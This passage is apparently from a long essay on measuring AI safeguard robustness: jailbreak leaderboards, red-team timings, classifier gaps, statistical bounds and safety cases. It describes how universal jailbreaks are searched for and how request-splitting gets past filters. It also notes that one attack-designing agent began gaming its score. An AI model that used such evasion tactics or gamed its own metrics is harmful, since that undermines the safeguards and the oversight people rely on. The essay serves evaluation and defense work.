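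The team wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per area, and if it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others. They then tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests and counted any that worked on at least 75% of them as a universal jailbreak for that area.

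| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 when only cyberattacks are considered. The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. An expert would also do much better than random search. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

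Ten of the expert's combinations worked as universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none did on the newer Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

#### How much a score of zero shows

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these models resist well-known jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that no combination of the 67 techniques works. If none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, the share of all combinations that work could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations, so some 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

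The automated scoring also made universal jailbreaks harder to find. An answer counted only if it was helpful, relevant and contained at least half of the expected harmful details. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, the scoring had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. With the formula for measured success rates from the first section, a jailbreak that truly works on 90% of requests would have an expected score of

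0.764 × 0.9 + 0.023 × 0.1 ≈ 0.69,

which is below the 75% threshold. To expect a passing score, it would have to work on about 98% of requests. The error rate must vary between jailbreaks, since hundreds did pass on Grok and Gemini, but the counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that it doesn't change the ranking.

The leaderboard's most important limit is that every attack was fixed in advance. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, including UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because they cost too much to run at this scale. The leaderboard is thus a large and varied static evaluation that separates weak safeguards from stronger ones but can't show how strong the best ones are.

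#### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI turned the test into a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering its inputs and outputs, training it to rank instructions by source, and testing combinations of jailbreaks.

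A model that fails the standard is weaker than it needs to be, because at least two competitors already resist the same attacks. But passing does not show that a model is secure, since it may still be easy to break in another way. Developers could also train their models on the listed techniques without making them safer in general, so the standard will stay useful only if FAR.AI keeps adding new techniques, as it plans to.

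*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. FAR.AI's test sets only a shared minimum, but it is an improvement because it gives buyers and governments the same measurement for four companies.

FAR.AI is independent of these companies but also works with them. Gleave, who leads it, discloses in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that it tests unreleased models for many developers. He complains that developers dispute the severity of what testers find and use confidentiality agreements that keep some findings private. Public results like the leaderboard may therefore be only part of what outside testers know.

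### UK AISI's results over time

UK AISI has tested safeguards for longer, and its team designs attacks for each system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, Davies said that the team had found a way to jailbreak every model it had tried. The time this took had risen sharply for some models but not for others.

| Comparison | Shortest time | Longest time |
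|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
| The same model on different topics | About 10 minutes (other harmful topics) | About 5 hours (biological weapons) |
| The latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies called time a rough measure. The ten-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew, whereas the seven hours may include time spent inventing a new one. The team's skill and tools also improve, which would make a newer model look weaker by this measure. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is more impressive given that improvement, though it comes from a single pair of models.

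Some news about jailbreaks seems contradictory because companies have put most of their effort to prevent them into a few dangerous subjects. A company can truthfully report that its model resists hours of requests about biological weapons on the same day that someone posts a screenshot of it saying something offensive.

Davies credited the progress to that effort, especially to separate classifiers and extra training. In a contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly more robust. FAR.AI's results fit this explanation, because its strongest performers came from companies that had spent more than a year improving layered safeguards. Davies still thought the field was "a long way from cracking it", because attackers had become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress.

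### Other tests in late 2026

Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since the leaderboard appeared. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI still seems to be ahead of Google. Its nonzero rates are consistent with FAR.AI's result, because a jailbreak that works once is much easier to find than one that works on three-quarters of all requests.

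In Gray Swan's November 2026 public contest, participants could adapt to the model they were attacking. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of participants succeeded at least once.

For cyberattacks, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from Scale AI on 1,849 prompts. The leading open-weight model gave a harmful response to 44% of them. Every leading closed model did so for less than 16%, and the best two closed models for less than 1%. An attacker refused by one of those two can switch to the open-weight model, so the strongest safeguards protect the public only where the model they guard can do something that others can't.

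Researchers at the technology company Cisco reached a gloomier conclusion about biological weapons, finding no model fully resistant to requests for help with them. They got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88% (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). "Fully resistant" is a demanding standard, since a model fails it by giving a single harmful answer. FAR.AI's standard is easier to meet, because a technique counts only if it works on most requests.

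#### False positives and changes after release

These success rates don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on both and includes a test of whether their refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques.

SecureBio also measures both, using 542 expert-written biology prompts, and repeats the test after a model's release. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers a month of tests on models from ten developers. Most results barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November. Both numbers are low, and the change shows that a figure measured at launch can become outdated without any public notice.

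#### A weakness hidden by another layer

SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why testers need access to separate layers. OpenAI provided several versions of the model, including one with the biological classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused a set of requests about evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders, although earlier OpenAI models had refused without classifiers. The full system refused all of the requests.

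The classifiers provided almost all of the protection, and an attacker who got past them would have met little resistance. A tester with access only to the full system would have concluded that nothing was wrong. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set even without classifiers. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the model's public release.

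### Anthropic's eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

Defense in depth also fails if a layer isn't running. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 14, 2026) that its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during that time and produced around 133 million exchanges.

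The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything on these platforms and stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Reviewers therefore had no list of suspicious conversations, and nobody saw the lack of flags as a reason to look for a fault.

Anthropic had left the vetting of contractors to outside vendors. It acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even relatively unsophisticated attackers, and that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have been hired. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of just rating prepared answers. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would have needed a job with a vendor. After that, the only safeguard would have been the refusals the model had learned.

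#### The review

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent on these platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises, and the remaining 62 from other sources.

That is a tiny number out of 133 million exchanges, which suggests that large-scale misuse was unlikely. It is weaker evidence that nobody misused the access. The review relied on one model, so its result depends on how many harmful conversations that model misses. Because the review searched the messages people sent, it may also have missed disguised requests like those that got past Anthropic's first classifiers.

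The red-teaming conversations are the hardest to rule out. Anthropic conceded that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed. The attacker's harmful requests would have looked like part of the job, so a conversation from a red-teaming exercise isn't necessarily innocent.

#### Earlier claims about the safeguards

The disclosure weakens two of Anthropic's earlier claims. In its May 2025 case for releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relied on public jailbreaks being available only occasionally, but a contractor could get past the classifiers on any day without one. The gap was still open in February 2026, when the company rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. That rating may have been right, but the company's monitoring had recorded nothing about these 133 million exchanges to support it.

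The gap would have shown up if someone had taken a request that the classifiers should block, sent it through every route to the model, and checked that it was blocked each time. That test is much simpler than more red-teaming of the public service, which would not have found the gap because the classifiers were running there.

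## What counts as evidence of robustness

No number of failed attacks can prove that a defense is robust, because a single successful one can refute the claim. Developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead in a different way.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | How a defense handles known attacks, in a test that others can repeat | Developers can tune a defense to the list |
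| Developers' own adaptive attacks | Whether the weaknesses they thought of are real | They may overlook a weakness or run the attack badly |
| Independent attacks | That a claim is false | The attack may contain a bug or exceed the threat model |
| Hours of red-teaming | How much effort these testers spent | A beginner's hour counts as much as an expert's |
| Bounties | Whether many different people can find a break for that reward | Someone with a jailbreak may prefer to sell it or keep it |
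| Cost to break | What one way of searching for a jailbreak costs | The cost drops to almost nothing once someone shares the jailbreak |
| Formal guarantee | That no attack within exact limits can work | Real attackers may not respect those limits |
| Safety case | How all the evidence supports a decision to release | One false assumption can undo the argument |

A low attack success rate can result from a weak attack as well as a strong defense. *AgentDyn* (2026), a study of security for AI agents, tested handmade adaptive prompt injections on three commercial models. The injections succeeded 2.1% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1, and *AgentDyn* concludes that attacks now lag behind defenses. But the automated search in the 2025 retest of twelve defenses succeeded in 75% of scenarios against an undefended GPT-5 Mini. The search used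 different tasks and could make hundreds of queries, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the handmade attacks were far from the best available.

A jailbreak bounty is more informative if it pays at least as much as other buyers would. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers also buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever an amateur attacker could afford them.

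Formal guarantees are the only evidence in the table that covers attacks nobody has invented yet. But Carlini and colleagues point out in their 2019 guidelines that the proofs usually apply only to specific images. A developer who certifies 1,000 test images still needs a separate proof for each new one.

### What zero successes can show

Suppose testers attack a chatbot 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance p of working, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

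p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If the true success rate were higher than 1%, a run of 300 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit on the success rate.

The 1% bound applies only to attempts like those the testers made. Suppose all 300 were in English, and the chatbot's filter can't read Welsh. An attacker who writes in Welsh might succeed every time, even though all 300 of the testers' attempts failed. The bound no longer holds once someone finds a technique like this that the testers didn't sample.

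Attempts are also rarely independent. If ten people each try 30 small variations on one idea, and each person's variations succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is about 26%.

### Why language models are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that robustness became harder to define, achieve and measure when researchers moved from image classifiers to language models. "Harmful" text has no formal definition, and it isn't clear what counts as an attack. For example, a user can make a chatbot print harmful text by pasting it in and asking the chatbot to repeat it, but this reveals no new weakness.

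Finding the worst case is also harder with text than with images. A program can improve an image attack in tiny steps, but it has to change text by at least one token at a time. Some of the most effective tactics, such as persuasion over a long conversation, are hard to turn into a score that a program can maximize. The scores may also be wrong, because a prompt that fools the chatbot can also fool the language model that judges its answers.

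Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to defend against than attacks on image classifiers, because a classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so developers can't easily specify which outputs to forbid.

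They recommend that each paper state whether it is about a practical danger or scientific understanding. A paper about a practical danger can use a loose definition of harm if the danger is obvious. A scientific paper should choose a narrow problem with exact rules, as image researchers did when they limited how much an attack could change each pixel. Exact rules make progress measurable but don't guarantee it, and the best image classifiers still make many mistakes under attack.

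### Attackers exaggerate too

Researchers who publish attacks want high numbers as much as those who publish defenses do. Many scoring programs count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Rando and colleagues cite *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) on this problem. That paper and later work on the "jailbreak tax" found that many of the answers counted as successes were poor or useless.

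One way to measure the jailbreak tax is to compare a model's accuracy on questions with known answers, with and without the jailbreak. In Anthropic's test on Claude Opus 4, one way of disguising the questions removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and another removed about half. Both jailbreaks could still count as complete successes in an attack success rate.

How much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers also matters to defenders, because a developer who assumes that every jailbreak ruins them will underestimate the danger from one that doesn't, like the second.

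A new attack may look better than older ones only because its developers ran the older ones with default settings. *Claudini* (2026), a study of AI agents that design attacks, found that tuning older attacks' settings often improved them substantially.

Carlini and colleagues recommend trying any new attack against a defense that researchers have already broken. If the attack fails there, it probably contains a mistake. The first attack on Ensemble everything everywhere exceeded its pixel limit, but this check would not have caught the error because the attack would have beaten a weak defense too.

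### Written standards

The checklist in the 2019 guidelines calls for developers of image defenses to state a threat model, design attacks for the specific defense, publish the code and trained model, and confirm that stronger attacks succeed more often. When the changes to the images are very large, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. This check would have exposed the impossible results for AI-Guardian and Sabre, which appeared years after the checklist.

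Carlini and colleagues warn against using the checklist as a pass-or-fail test. They describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient", because a useless defense might satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defenses don't.

For deployed language models, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
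2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working.
3. Collect evidence that they work, some of it from outsiders or reviewed by them.
4. Plan regular retests.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

A developer who completes the first step before testing can't easily redefine success afterwards. The principles don't set a numerical threshold, though, so two companies could follow every step and reach different standards of safety.

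GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends shared benchmarks that include false-positive rates, and a separate assessment of each major way a company offers its model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases based on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities from cases based on safeguards to contain a capable model.

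Clymer and colleagues wrote an example of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The developer pays red-teamers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. It then estimates the yearly harm from amateur attackers:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R with and without the AI model, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

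In this calculation, safeguards reduce risk by using up the attacker's time. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r of them past the safeguards, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

For example, an attacker who makes 10 requests a day needs 10 days to make 100 requests to an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds 20 days, the attacker needs 30 days to reach the same chance of success. The risk falls sharply if most attackers give up before then, but hardly at all if most would persist for a year.

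The example also covers what happens after a universal jailbreak appears. In one simulation, risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after the safeguards stopped working entirely, so a developer who promised to respond within one month would have had time. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters" and say the approach is hard to justify for harms that need only a few requests.

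The format is useful because developers must write down assumptions that a success rate leaves out. Two assumptions in the example have failed in practice. The first is that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, but Anthropic's early human tests used classifiers that blocked far more harmless requests than the released version did. The second is that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because outsiders seem unlikely to remove them. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the classifiers were turned off by a software setting, not by an outsider.

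### Can AI test a defense before publication?

Independent retests are scarce partly because they take a lot of work. In their 2018 study of image defenses, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as testing them. If AI could do this work, every defense could face a serious attack before publication.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents could break defenses for image classifiers. The benchmark has 51 implementations of real defenses and 24 simplified ones from a course for students. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the usual limits on how much they can change. It succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

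| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Messy code explains much of the gap. According to the March 2025 version of the paper, the best agent at the time, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got only 31 of the 51 real defenses into a form it could attack and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses that used an outdated software library. The researchers had trouble too, and could run the defenses from only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code, usually after a few hours' work on each.

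A developer testing a new defense already has working code, so automatic testing before publication should be easier than it was in the benchmark. The benchmark tests cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. But the agents failed against most of the real defenses, including some that people had already broken, so surviving such a test in 2025 was weak evidence of robustness.

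No scores for 2026 models seem to be public. The project's online log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no Claude model newer than 3.7 Sonnet. Today's models would probably do much better. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Claude Mythos Preview a "step-change" over earlier models at exploiting flaws in ordinary software, but that is a different skill from breaking adversarial example defenses.

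The evidence for language-model defenses is more direct. In *Claudini*, attacks designed by AI agents succeeded every time in a test against MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defenses in the 2025 retest. The best earlier automated attack succeeded 82% of the time. *Claudini* argues that surviving such agents should be the "minimum bar" for a new defense. However, the agents needed access to the model's internals. One also began to game its score when it could no longer find real improvements, so people still have to check the results.

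*AutoDojo* (2026) tests prompt-injection defenses using few queries and no specially trained attacker. Of the ten defenses it tested, some still gave protection, especially those that limit what an agent can do. By October, *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for agents, was using AutoDojo and two other public tools to prepare separate attacks on its own defense and on each rival. This comparison is fairer than *RATION*'s, which reused attacks designed for one defense on the others.

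Automatic retesting before publication is therefore already practical for many prompt-injection defenses, and journals and conferences could reasonably require it. A failed test would keep reviewers from accepting a false claim, but a passed test would be less informative, particularly if the developers had adjusted the defense until one familiar attack tool stopped working against it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) automatically turns papers on jailbreaks into working tests, which could reduce that problem by supplying more varied attacks. It also proposes doing the same for papers on defenses.

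### Worst-case failure or attacker cost

Researchers who focus on the worst case argue that attackers deliberately look for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker might find it directly. Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but see little progress in the worst case. They add that rare successes become more dangerous as models become more capable.

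Clymer and colleagues, like Anthropic, instead ask whether safeguards take up enough of an attacker's time to prevent harm. Requiring safeguards to be unbreakable would rule out some that stop most amateurs. A cost estimate, such as FAR.AI's price per jailbreak, can also help decide whether to release a model. Knowing that someone could eventually break the model's safeguards is less useful, because that is true of nearly every model.

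The right standard depends largely on how quickly harm follows once a defense is broken and whether the developer can respond in time. The effort an attack takes is a sensible measure when someone needs months of help from a monitored service to build a weapon, but a poor one for a model that people can download or an agent that could make an irreversible payment after reading one email. Sharing also matters, because a jailbreak that took an expert days to find may take someone else minutes to copy.

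### Open or secret defenses

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by using the system. Rando and colleagues warn that secrecy prevents rigorous testing, so a company may mistake a lack of published breaks for security.

Companies have practical reasons for secrecy. Publishing a classifier's parameters would let attackers practice in private, without risking their accounts. Under the AI Security Institute's principles, developers need not share commercially sensitive details with everyone, and Rando and colleagues agree that hidden, layered safeguards have protected users.

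Secrecy protects a deployed classifier better than a released tool such as Glaze, because the company can retrain the classifier after a leak. But each blocked request still helps an attacker locate the classifier's boundary. Secrecy can delay attackers, but it shouldn't count as evidence of robustness. A company can keep the details from the public and still give them to independent testers, as long as those testers are free to publish whether the defense survived.
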